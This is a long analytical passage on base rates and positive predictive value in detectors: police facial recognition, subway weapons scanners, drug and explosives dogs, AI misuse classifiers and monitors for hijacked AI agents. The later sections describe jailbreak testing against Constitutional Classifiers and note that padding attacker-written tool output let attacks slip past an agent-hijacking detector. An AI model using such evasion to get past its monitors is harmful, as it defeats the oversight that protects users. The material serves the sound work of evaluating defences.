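A difference in base rates could explain this even if the two systems were equally accurate. If few people on the watchlist pass the camera, there will be few correct alerts, however good the software is.

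British Transport Police has offered another explanation. A spokesperson says in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) that the force set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. But the force's published threshold is 0.64, the same setting the Met used in every deployment on its 2026 record. If British Transport Police kept to 0.64, the threshold cannot explain why it had no correct alerts while the Met had thousands.

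The watchlists are a more likely cause. The Met's lists in 2026 held about 15,000 to 19,000 people. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes lists of several hundred to a few thousand, and during the trial the force included only people it was interested in itself. Without help from the cameras, its officers also arrested four people at these deployments who were wanted by other forces. So wanted people were at the stations, but they may not have been on the list.

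A rough calculation suggests that the length of the list was not the only reason the rail trial produced no correct alerts. The Met had about one correct alert for every 1,600 faces in 2026. At that rate, the first 330,000 faces of the rail trial would have produced about 200. If correct alerts are proportional to the length of the list, a list of 2,000 people would still have produced about 23, and a list of 500 about six. Either the people on the rail force's list were much less likely to pass the cameras than those on the Met's, or the cameras missed some of them. The rail force warns in its policy that the system may miss more true matches in busy areas. The published results can't show which explanation is right, because either would result in no correct alerts.

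A PPV from a single alert means very little. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) reports that UK border officials scanned 3,571 faces in three sessions at the port of Holyhead. They had one alert, which was correct, so the PPV was 100%. The rail trial's 0% is no more reliable as an estimate. The lack of correct alerts among that trial's 330,000 faces is better evidence, because it implies that the long-run rate of correct alerts was probably below one in 110,000 faces.

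The false-alert rates of the two trials are uncertain too. One false alert in 330,000 faces is compatible with a long-run rate between about one in 13 million and one in 59,000. The true rate at one of the two sites, Croydon or the stations, could be several times the rate at the other, and trials of this size might not show it.

### Correct matches, arrests and misses

The Met counts an alert as correct when the person flagged is the one in the watchlist photograph. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged in 2024–25 were not wanted for arrest. The Met's figures support this. It made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, or 46%, and some of the people arrested were not wanted when the camera flagged them. One man was on the watchlist because a court had restricted his internet use, and officers arrested him after they stopped him and found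 he had broken the order.

Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the Met wanted 347. These groups may overlap, so at most 896 people were already wanted, equal to 43% of the number of alerts.

The force can reply that its watchlists are also meant to include people it does not want to arrest, such as registered sex offenders and others under court conditions. Stopping them lets officers check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Whether the other 27 stops were successes depends on whether the screening is meant to check compliance or to find people to arrest, not on how good the software is.

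The Met's 2026 record makes it possible to calculate a result for each definition:

| Definition of a successful alert | Calculation | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Not a confirmed mismatch with the watchlist photograph | 2,863 ÷ 2,880 | 99.4% |
| The police made an arrest | about 1,500 ÷ 2,880 | 52% |

Officers recorded "no action" after about 1,050 alerts, or 36%. A member of the public who hears that the system is 99.4% accurate might not expect that share to be so high.

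Denominators also matter to the dispute over race. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the false alerts of 2024–25 were black. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The 80% is a share of false alerts, whereas the risk to a black passer-by is the number of false alerts on black people divided by the number of black people scanned. If 60% of the people scanned were black, an unbiased system would still produce at least eight false alerts on black people out of ten about 17% of the time. If 40% were, it would do so only about 1% of the time. Nobody can judge the Met's reply without knowing what share of the people scanned were black.

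The Met's record does not include misses. If the cameras recognised 90% of the listed people who passed in 2024–25, the 2,067 correct alerts would imply about 2,300 passes by listed people and 230 misses. If they recognised only 45%, there would have been about 4,600 such passes and more than 2,500 misses. Every figure the Met announced, including the PPV and the number of arrests, would be the same in both cases.

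A police force can measure a facial recognition system's sensitivity by adding volunteers to the watchlist, sending them past the camera a known number of times and counting the alerts. A Home Office policy, *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, calls this the true recognition rate. The College of Policing says forces should record it.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested AI weapons scanners from Evolv at 20 subway stations. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports the results from a four-sentence police statement. In 30 days, the police made 2,749 scans and had 118 false alarms, which the police called a rate of 4.29%. The scans found 12 knives and no guns.

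The 4.29% rate is the share of all scans that produced a false alarm. If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms in total, and the other measures follow.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per scan | 118 ÷ 2,749 | 4.29% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 118 ÷ 130 | 90.8% |
| PPV if the target is any knife or gun | 12 ÷ 130 | 9.2% |
| PPV if the target is a gun | 0 ÷ 130 | 0% |

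If the police wanted only guns, the 12 alarms for knives were also false, and the false-alarm rate was 130 in 2,749, or 4.73%. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry, such as pocket knives. The PPV for illegal weapons is therefore between 0% and 9.2%.

Weapon scanners raise the same problem, because police officers carry guns through many of them. Suppose a scanner raises 100 alarms: 80 for harmless objects, 15 for officers' pistols and five for visitors' weapons. Its PPV is 20% for all weapons but only 5% for the weapons that the guards want to keep out. A vendor could count the officers' guns as successful detections, although nobody needed a scanner to find them.

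The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to people who cannot afford them, called the subway trial "objectively a failure". It clearly failed as a way of finding guns, since the police had to deal with 130 alarms and found no guns. But the result does not show that the scanners miss guns. If one rider in 10,000 had a gun and the scanners detected every one, a trial of 2,749 scans would still find none about 76% of the time. To measure sensitivity, the police would have had to send people carrying guns through the scanners.

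The statement also left out the number of riders who refused a scan. Anyone with a gun had a reason to refuse, so guns may have been rarer among the people scanned than among all riders. A supporter of the scanners might count these refusals as deterrence, but nobody can check that without figures. Earlier in the month of the announcement, the police had said they were still evaluating the trial and had not signed a contract with Evolv.

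### Flag rates of AI misuse classifiers

AI companies tend to publish even less about their screens for misuse. The figure they publish most often is the flag rate, which doesn't show how many flags are correct.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses programs called Constitutional Classifiers to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The test was a "shadow deployment", meaning that the new version judged the traffic without affecting the replies. The flag rate, which the paper defines as the share of queries refused, was 0.05%. The first version had refused 0.38%.

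A flag rate does set an upper limit on the PPV. The expression in square brackets in the earlier PPV formula is the flag rate, so the formula shortens to:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ flag rate

Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so:

PPV ≤ base rate ÷ flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues give no base rate, so suppose that one query in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse. Ten million queries would include 100 bad ones. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier would flag 5,000 queries, and even if it caught all 100 bad ones, only 2% of its flags would be right. The first version would have flagged 38,000, of which at most 0.26% could be right. The table gives this upper limit for other base rates.

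| Assumed base rate | Highest possible PPV at a 0.38% flag rate | Highest possible PPV at a 0.05% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 0.2% |

The first row also shows a limit on sensitivity. If one query in 1,000 is bad and the classifier flags only 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, it can catch at most half of the bad ones. In general, sensitivity cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the base rate.

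The real PPV may be far below the limit. A program that flagged 0.05% of queries at random would have the same flag rate as Anthropic's classifier, but its PPV would be no higher than the base rate. The limit can only rule out PPV claims that are too high. The subway scanners raised alarms on 4.7% of scans, so if one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, at most about 0.2% of alarms could be for guns.

A flag rate is more informative about the burden on innocent users, because the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than the flag rate when bad queries are rare. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore fairly present the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as good news for ordinary users. But these are percentages of queries, and one person may send many, so the share of users who are refused at least once could be much higher. Chemists and biologists would probably be refused more often than others, because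 their questions look more like bad queries.

The new system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% reported in the original work, but only about 32% lower than the 0.073% of production queries refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The first had a threshold chosen to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. Flag rates from different companies are therefore hard to compare, because a gap between them may come from differences in their users.

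A low flag rate is also worth little unless the screen catches what it is meant to catch, since a classifier that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. As evidence that their classifier works, Cunningham and colleagues report that testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. This is not a miss rate, because they counted a weakness only when an attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and one such attack could work repeatedly for anyone who learned of it. The comparison between versions also rests on very few events, since one intermediate design had two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts.

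### What a report should publish

A published result should define the target, the alert and the unit of counting, such as a face, a scan, a query or a person. It should also give the dates, the place or product, and the threshold, so that readers can tell whether two results are comparable. Readers can calculate the main measures from the counts in the table below. The columns show which of these counts the Met, the New York police (as reported by ABC News) and Anthropic published for the screens in this section.

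| Number to publish | Metropolitan Police, 2026 | ABC News, 2024 trial | Cunningham and colleagues, shadow deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases screened | Yes, estimated | Yes | No |
| Alerts | Yes | Only by adding up the results | As a percentage only |
| Alerts that a check found right | Yes | Yes, but not whether the knives were illegal | No |
| Alerts that a check found wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
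| Alerts that nobody checked | Yes | No | No |
| Known targets presented in a test, and how many drew an alert | No | No | No, only the number of weaknesses that testers found |

The first five counts give the flag rate and the PPV, with a range for the PPV if some alerts went unchecked. The last row gives the sensitivity. If the test targets were about as hard to detect as real ones, a reader can estimate the base rate by dividing the number of correct alerts by the sensitivity and then by the number of cases screened.

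Operators should also publish what happened after the alerts, because a correct match may lead to an arrest, a routine check or nothing. The Home Office table for Holyhead lists alerts, "interventions" and arrests separately, and shows that the one correct alert led to an intervention but no arrest. Where errors may affect some groups more than others, operators should publish the number of people screened and the number of false alerts for each group. If they use a watchlist, they should give its length and the reasons people are on it.

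## Testing a detector before it is used

A test needs cases with the target to measure sensitivity and cases without it to measure the false-alarm rate. If every room in a test holds drugs, the test can't show how often the dog would alert in a clean room. The clean cases must also include things that are easy to mistake for the target, because real searches include them. Dogs' and people's error rates can change when the target becomes rare, so the tester has to make it rare in the test too.

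### Tests with a drug in every search

In 2014, Jezierski and colleagues published a test of 164 drug dogs trained by the Polish police. According to the National Canine Research Council's *Efficacy of drug detection by fully-trained police dogs varies by breed*, the researchers hid marijuana, hashish, amphetamines, cocaine or heroin and ran 1,219 searches of rooms, luggage, cars and outdoor areas. The experimenter knew where the drugs were, but the handlers did not.

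Overall, 87.7% of the results were correct indications and 5.3% were false ones. In the other 7.0%, the dog failed to find the drug within ten minutes. The dogs did much worse with cars. The table adds figures from *Study* (2014) by NORML, a US group that campaigns for legal marijuana. The misses marked "about" are 100% minus the other two figures.

| Setting | Correct | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
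| All searches | 87.7% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Rooms the dog knew | 83% | 10% | about 7% |
| Outside cars | 63.5% | 22% | 15% |
| Inside cars | 57.9% | 36% | about 6% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, and there is no column for dogs that correctly found nothing. The figures leave out any searches the researchers ran with no drug hidden, and the National Canine Research Council mentions no such searches in its account of the method.

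The 5.3% is therefore how often dogs pointed to the wrong spot in places that did contain a drug. It does not measure the share of clean cars or rooms that would draw an alert, or the share of alerts in the street that would be wrong. About 94% of the dogs' indications were right (87.7 ÷ 93.0), but the base rate was 100%.

The false-alarm rate in clean places could be higher or lower than 5.3%. The dogs found the drug after 64 seconds on average, but a dog in a clean car keeps searching, which gives it more time to make a mistake. On the other hand, some wrong indications may have come from drug odour that had drifted from its source, which cannot happen where there is no drug.

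NORML describes the 22% as how often dogs indicated drugs "when they were not" present. That is a misreading if every search had a drug. A dog that alerts at the wrong door of a car makes an error in the test, but police who then search the whole car will find the drugs.

The PPV depends heavily on the missing false-alert rate. Suppose 10% of the cars that police screen contain drugs and a dog detects 63.5% of them from outside. If it also alerts on 5% of clean cars, 59% of its alerts are right. If it alerts on 22% of clean cars, 24% are right, and if it alerts on 40%, 15% are right. The Polish results are compatible with all three rates. Jezierski and colleagues concluded that they had shown drug dogs to be useful. Their results are good evidence that the dogs find drugs, but cannot show whether an alert on a car is usually right.

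A newer test sensibly included decoys, but it too had no drug-free rooms. Rice and Velasco (2023), in *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds*, tested 34 drug dogs in large rooms that each held four drugs and three kinds of decoy: dog food, plastic bags and dryer sheets. Thirty-two dogs found all four drugs, and only two gave a false alert.

Rice and Velasco define the false-alert rate as false alerts divided by the number of hidden drugs, so two false alerts and 136 hidden drugs give 1.5%. If they had hidden eight drugs in each room and the dogs had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have halved to 0.7%, although the dogs would have been no better at ignoring harmless things. The paper also compares a rate of 11% for German shepherds, which is one dog out of nine, with a rate of 8% from the Polish study, which counted searches rather than dogs.

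### Blanks and distractors

The test of 56 explosives-dog teams by Karpinsky and colleagues included searches without a target. One room held only cinnamon, glue, masking tape and empty containers, and one line of luggage held only a banana, dryer sheets, duct tape and seven clean bags. Elsewhere, the researchers put explosives beside blanks, which are empty containers of the kind that holds the target, and distractors, which are harmless items with a smell of their own.

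In searches designed to resemble real work, the dogs alerted on 14% of distractors and 8% of blanks. In the certification searches, they alerted on 8% of distractors and 7% of blanks. A test that used only blanks would therefore have understated the dogs' false alert rate, especially for real work.

Sharpie pens and anti-static bags drew the most false alerts. Trainers often label explosives with these pens and store them in these bags, so some dogs had probably learned to treat the smell of this equipment as a sign of explosives. A tester who uses the same equipment with every target and no clean sample would count alerts to its smell as correct.

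A short test can also produce a perfect score by luck. In the luggage test described earlier, finding all four targets among the 24 pieces with no false alerts would still be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47% and a false-alarm rate as high as 14%. At a base rate of 1%, a dog with those rates would be right in only about 3% of its alerts. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean cases with no false alarms.

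### Dogs that rarely find anything

Calculating a PPV for a lower base rate normally assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same. Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues at Texas Tech University tested this assumption in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*. They trained 18 dogs to detect smokeless powder, a propellant. In each trial, a computer sent odours to three ports. A dog alerted by holding its nose in one port for four seconds, or gave an all-clear by checking all three and then staying away.

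The dogs worked in two nearly identical rooms. At first, 90% of trials in both rooms included the target. The researchers then cut this to 10% in one room for five days and kept it at 90% in the other.

| | Target in 90% of trials | Target in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 94% | 47% |
| Trials the dog did not complete in 45 seconds | 3% | 53% |
| False alerts, as a share of all trials | 3% | 13% |
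| Alerts when the dog sniffed the port with the target | 98% | 98% |

The last row shows that the dogs could still recognise the target. They missed it because they had stopped searching properly. When the researchers again put the target in 90% of trials, all 18 dogs recovered in the first session.

The rise in false alerts from 3% to 13% is probably misleading, because both figures are percentages of all trials, including those with a target. In the room with frequent targets, only 10% of trials were blank, so the dogs had few chances to alert when there was nothing to find. They correctly gave the all-clear in 82.5% of those blank trials and, if the trials they failed to complete were spread evenly, alerted falsely in about 15%. In the room with rare targets, they alerted falsely in at most 15% of blank trials. The false-alarm rate on blank trials may therefore have hardly changed while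 sensitivity fell by half.

About 97% of alerts were right in the first room and 26% in the second. If the dogs' error rates had stayed the same, the lower share of targets would have reduced the share of correct alerts to about 41%. The rest of the fall is due to the dogs' poorer searching.

DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues went on to test a remedy in *Part, III*. During training, they gradually reduced the share of trials containing a target from 90% to 20% for nine dogs and kept it at 90% for the other nine. When they tested both groups with a target in 10% of trials, the first group found 98% of the targets and the second found 71%. These figures leave out one dog from the first group that stopped performing in both rooms, so the remedy may not suit every dog.

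In a second experiment, 23 certified explosives dogs worked with their usual handlers and six odour boxes. When two of 20 trials contained a target, the dogs were correct 67% of the time. A dog that never alerted would have been correct 90% of the time. Unlike the laboratory dogs, they nearly always completed the search, perhaps because their handlers sent them back to boxes 832 times. Their main error was alerting falsely, in 27% to 31% of trials. Even if every dog had found both targets, only about 26% of the alerts would have been correct.

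That result may exaggerate the effect of rare targets. The dogs had just done a warm-up in which every trial had a target, and they had not practised giving an all-clear with the boxes, so the low score may partly reflect the sudden change.

DeChant and colleagues then trained 12 of the working dogs with steadily rarer targets and 11 with a target in 90% of trials. After three days of training, they tested the dogs in sessions with targets in 10%, 5% and none of the trials. The dogs trained with rarer targets were correct in 92% of trials (the abstract gives 93%), and the other dogs in 82%. The other dogs had also improved by 16 percentage points since the first test, so some of the gain came from practice with the boxes.

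Here too, a dog that never alerted would have scored 95%. The false alert rates are more informative, at 8% of trials in the first group and 17% in the second. If the dogs had found all three targets in the 60 trials, 38% of alerts would have been right in the first group and 22% in the second. The training was useful, but most alerts would still have been false.

Few dogs get this kind of training. DeChant and colleagues cite a survey of 38 professional handlers in which 75% ran at most one blank search per training session and 13% never ran any.

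### A more cautious dog

Rare targets can also make dogs more cautious without making them stop searching. *Influences of indication response requirement and target prevalence on dogs' performance* (2022), a study in the University of Waikato's research archive, tested four dogs on an automated apparatus without a handler. The dogs reported the solvent amyl acetate by keeping their noses in a light beam. As the target became rarer, they became less willing to report it, but their ability to distinguish it from other samples did not change significantly.

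In signal detection terms, the dogs' threshold rose while d′ stayed about the same, though the study used the related measures log d and log B. With only four dogs, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of ability. In a separate experiment, five dogs became cautious in the same way when they had to hold the beam for longer, so a trainer can change a dog's threshold by changing how much effort an alert takes.

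The Texas Tech and Waikato results may be compatible. The Texas Tech dogs failed mostly because they did not search after the share of targets dropped from 90% to 10% from one session to the next. When the researchers lowered the share in steps, eight of nine dogs kept searching. A dog may give up if it has not learned to expect long stretches without a target, and become cautious if it has. Neither research team tested this explanation directly.

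### People searching baggage

People who search X-ray images of bags for weapons also miss a larger share of the weapons when weapons are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with simulated bags in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of images contain one.

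*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms, and decide sooner that a bag is clean. This matches the caution of the Waikato dogs. Eye-tracking also shows that people look at fewer objects in each image, which is closer to what the Texas Tech dogs did when they did not sniff every port. Both changes can happen in the same search.

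The effect on the PPV depends on which error rate falls more. The table starts with the earlier drug dog, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, at a base rate of 1%. The rows with a stricter threshold assume the bell curves from the first section.

| What changes when the target is rare | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| The threshold rises by half a standard deviation | 78% | 1.6% | 33% |
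| The threshold rises by one standard deviation | 61% | 0.4% | 60% |
| The dog ignores half of all cases | 45% | 2.5% | 15% |
| The dog misses half of the targets it used to find, with no fewer false alarms | 45% | 5% | 8% |

The PPV rises when the false-alarm rate falls by a larger factor than the sensitivity. If both fall by the same factor, the likelihood ratio and the PPV do not change. A PPV calculated from a test with frequent targets may therefore be too low for a searcher who becomes more cautious and too high for one who stops looking.

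PPV can also improve while the dog misses many more carriers. In the third row, most alerts are right, but the dog misses 39% of carriers instead of 10%. An agency that looked only at the share of searches that succeeded would think its dog had improved.

One remedy is to add targets. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues describe an experiment by Porritt and colleagues in which dogs searched an area 36 times without finding anything, and half of them then missed explosives hidden there. Dogs that had regularly found a harmless trained odour in the same area did better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve people's search for rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, so it seems to have made people more willing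 to report a target.

### AI test sets with too many attacks

An AI classifier with a fixed threshold does not change in this way, because it computes the same score for a message whether the previous thousand were harmless or not. A tester can therefore use a test set with many attacks and calculate the PPV for a lower base rate. This wastes less data than discarding attacks until they are realistically rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that discarding attacks made the uncertainty range for one detector about two and a half times as wide.

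However, the model itself can change if the operator uses it through another company's servers. *HALLMARK* ran two Claude models on the same references in May and September 2026. Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 12.7% to 16.1%. An operator who rents a model needs to repeat the test periodically.

Many evaluations also leave out the calculation for a realistic base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, examines 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal AI agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases in the test sets that also included harmless sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share.

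The researchers then tested detectors of their own. One of them, listed in the earlier table of likelihood ratios, combined counts of the tools an agent had used, such as mail or payment programs, with ten measures of its behaviour. Its AUROC was high, at 0.879, but most of its alerts would be wrong if 2% of sessions were attacks. In 1,000 sessions, 20 would be attacks, and the detector would raise about 203 alerts, of which 15 would be right, giving a PPV of 7.6%.

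In the researchers' own test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, 80% of the same detector's alerts were right. With the same error rates, that figure would be 44% at the lowest share of attacks in the 11 evaluations and 96% at the highest. Readers therefore can't learn much from a published precision unless the paper also states the share of attacks.

The choice of harmless sessions also affects the detector's PPV, because it flags hard negatives (harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks) about three times as often as ordinary ones. At a 2% attack rate, PPV is 0.117 if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 comes from a mix with 27% hard negatives. Changing the base rate from 1% to about 3% would have a similar effect.

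### When the best detector stays the best

An operator choosing between detectors may care more about which is better than about the exact PPV. *HALLMARK* reports that the base rate does not affect that choice. When the share of bad references varied from 1% to 5%, the order of the detectors by PPV stayed essentially the same. When two detectors screen the same cases, the one with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher PPV, as in the earlier comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1.

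The October study's finding that rankings can reverse does not contradict this, because the researchers changed the tools in the sessions, not the base rate. They hid the names of more and more tools from the detectors to imitate an agent that uses tools the detector has never seen. The table compares three detectors when they know all the tools and when they know none. Its likelihood ratios come from the published error rates. For two of the detectors, the ratio with no known tools is an upper limit, because it assumes they catch every attack.

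| Detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-alarm rate, all known | False-alarm rate, none known | Likelihood ratio, all known | Likelihood ratio, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% | 4.0 | at most 1.5 |
| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% | 15 | at most 1.4 |

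At every base rate, the best of the three detectors is the one that reads the order of tool calls if the tools are familiar, and the one that ignores tools if they are unfamiliar. The latter's lead over the second detector disappears when about half of the tool calls use known tools. As *HALLMARK* says, the ranking stays the same when attacks become more or less common, but it may change if the attacks or the harmless sessions look different.

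The reversal comes from how the third detector represents unfamiliar tools. It uses the same set of numbers for all of them, but no unfamiliar tool appeared in training, so training never gave those numbers useful values. They push almost every session's score towards "attack". The researchers largely solved this by hiding one tool name in five at random during training. When none of the tools were known, the retrained detector's AUROC was 0.794, up from 0.674. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of familiarity.

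The reversal may be less common in practice. The sessions came from AgentDrift, a collection written by a language model. The researchers did not consistently find the reversal between the first two detectors on recorded runs of real AI agents. But thresholds were unreliable even for a detector without the technical fault, so an operator should still check a threshold on local sessions.

*HALLMARK* reports a similar problem with references. Models tend to treat recent papers as fake because their training data ends before the papers were published. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers in the main test and 76% of more recent ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged fewer real papers than Sonnet 4.6 in the main test, at 10% against 12.7%. On recent papers, it wrongly flagged at least 59.5%, against 12% for Sonnet. A journal that mostly checks recent references could choose the wrong model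 if it relied on the main test.

The ranking can also change with what the detector is meant to catch. *HALLMARK* normally counts a real paper cited with the wrong venue or authors as a bad reference. If a journal wants to catch only invented papers, flags on those references become false alarms, and a different checker ranks first.

### Targets unlike those in training

A detector may also miss targets that differ from its training examples. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports this problem in the word-frequency detector whose alerts were mostly right at a 2% attack rate. The detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. Without retraining, it had an AUROC of 0.520, barely better than guessing, on AgentDojo, a different collection made from recorded agent runs. At its original threshold, it flagged nothing there, missing all 2,294 successful attacks.

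The detector had learned the wording of the artificial sessions instead of the signs of an attack. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless training sessions but in under 5% of its attacks. In AgentDojo, a search for five fixed phrases separates successful attacks from harmless runs almost perfectly. A high score on either collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector would recognise a new attack.

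Real attackers can also change their methods on purpose. Tool outputs tend to be shorter in AgentDrift's attacks than in its harmless sessions, and the attacker writes part of that output. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 caught 3% of attacks instead of 77%. They did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent, but the drop shows how much a test result can depend on attackers not adapting.

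A detector that applies a more general test may work better on new cases. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without being trained on either collection, although Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate it and may have adjusted it in response to the results. But with Llama 3.3 as its language model, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

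Certified dogs can miss a target that seems much easier than the one they know. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, investigated why two explosives dogs had searched an abandoned bag without alerting to the 13 kg of explosive inside, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. The dogs' agency regularly trained them on a similar mixture, but with samples of only 30 g.

The agency retested all seven of its dogs with four separate bags in an open field. All seven found the 30 g training sample, so the unusual setting was not the problem. Only two alerted on the 13 kg target, and both also alerted on at least one of the two bags filled with newspaper. The other five alerted on neither newspaper bag. The dogs therefore detected the 13 kg target in 29% of searches and falsely alerted in 14% to 29% of searches of clean bags, which gives a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2.

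The explosive in the bag differed slightly from the training sample, which could also have caused the misses. To check this, the agency put 30 g of the confiscated material in a line of five boxes. The dogs found it in 10 of 14 trials, so the quantity seems to have mattered more than the composition. A much larger amount gives off a much stronger odour, which can smell different from a weak one, at least to people.

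The agency then trained the dogs on 30 g of the confiscated material until each had found it three times in a row. On the next test with the full 13 kg, only three of the seven found it, about what guessing among three bags would produce. The handlers then began rewarding correct alerts on the large bag and correcting mistakes. Five dogs found it on the second trial and six on the third. Seven dogs are too few for a precise estimate, but all seven would have passed a certification test that used small samples. The agency has since changed its training.

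## Measuring a detector in use when only flagged cases are checked

Operators of a detector in use usually check only the cases it flags. Police search the travellers a drug dog alerts to and let the others walk on. A company's reviewers read only the conversations that its misuse screen flags. From their records, operators can work out how often an alert led to a find, but not how many targets the detector missed or what share of clean cases it flags.

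### The New South Wales record

One of the largest public records comes from New South Wales, Australia, where police use dogs to screen people at railway stations, pubs and festivals. The state's Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, had to review the first two years under a new law. The resulting *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covers 17 dogs, which gave 10,211 alerts between February 2002 and February 2004. Police searched almost everyone the dogs picked out and found drugs 2,664 times, or in 26% of alerts.

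Later find rates are similar. Police found nothing after 11,248 of 14,102 alerts in 2011, a find rate of 20%, according to press figures in NACDL and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae*. The two American groups, one of defence lawyers and one for civil liberties, filed the brief in the US Supreme Court case *Florida v. Harris*. InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) reports more than 94,000 searches after dog alerts from 2013 to June 2023. Nearly 71,000 of them found no drugs, a find rate of about 25%.

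These rates probably understate how many of the people searched had drugs on them, because searches can miss drugs. One handler told the Ombudsman that officers had searched a man holding a bread roll and found nothing. The handler went back, pulled the roll apart and found about 10 grams of drugs inside.

The averages also hide large differences between districts and between dogs. In the Ombudsman's data, police found drugs after 47% of alerts in Flemington, a police district with a major festival site, but after only 15% in Burwood. The figures for individual dogs ranged from 7% to 56%. Differences in the base rate could explain some of this, but the odds of a find were 17 times higher for the dog with the highest figure than for the dog with the lowest, and only five times higher in Flemington than in Burwood. Some dogs and handlers were therefore probably more accurate than others, unless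 the extreme figures come from dogs with very few alerts.

### Strip searches with and without a dog

New South Wales also has figures for searches that no dog prompted. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) compiles police data on strip searches from 2014 to 2023, which the Greens politician Cate Faehrmann obtained through questions in parliament. Police carried out 82,471 strip searches in that period and found drugs in 11,136. Of all these searches, 6,716 followed a dog's alert, and police found drugs in 2,713 of those, or 40.4%.

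Subtracting the dog searches from the totals leaves 75,755 strip searches on other grounds, of which 8,423 (11.1%) found drugs. The table does the same subtraction for individual years.

| Year | Strip searches after a dog's alert | Share that found drugs | Strip searches on other grounds | Share that found drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 586 | 40% | 2,368 | 23% |
| 2016 | 572 | 42% | 13,707 | 7% |
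| 2018 | 1,522 | 33% | 12,939 | 8% |
| 2020 | 285 | 63% | 6,833 | 14% |
| 2023 | 442 | 67% | 4,014 | 17% |
| All ten years | 6,716 | 40% | 75,755 | 11% |

Strip searches after a dog alert found drugs more often than strip searches on other grounds in each of the ten years, and over the whole period their odds of finding drugs were about five times as high. Redfern Legal Centre calls the use of dogs "statistically inaccurate" because six in ten searches after an alert found nothing, but searches on other grounds failed much more often.

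The gap still does not measure the dogs' contribution, because officers choose whom to strip search after an alert. Under police procedure, an alert alone is not grounds for any search, and officers should first question and observe the person. The people they then strip search may have seemed nervous, admitted to carrying something, or already been found with drugs in an ordinary search.

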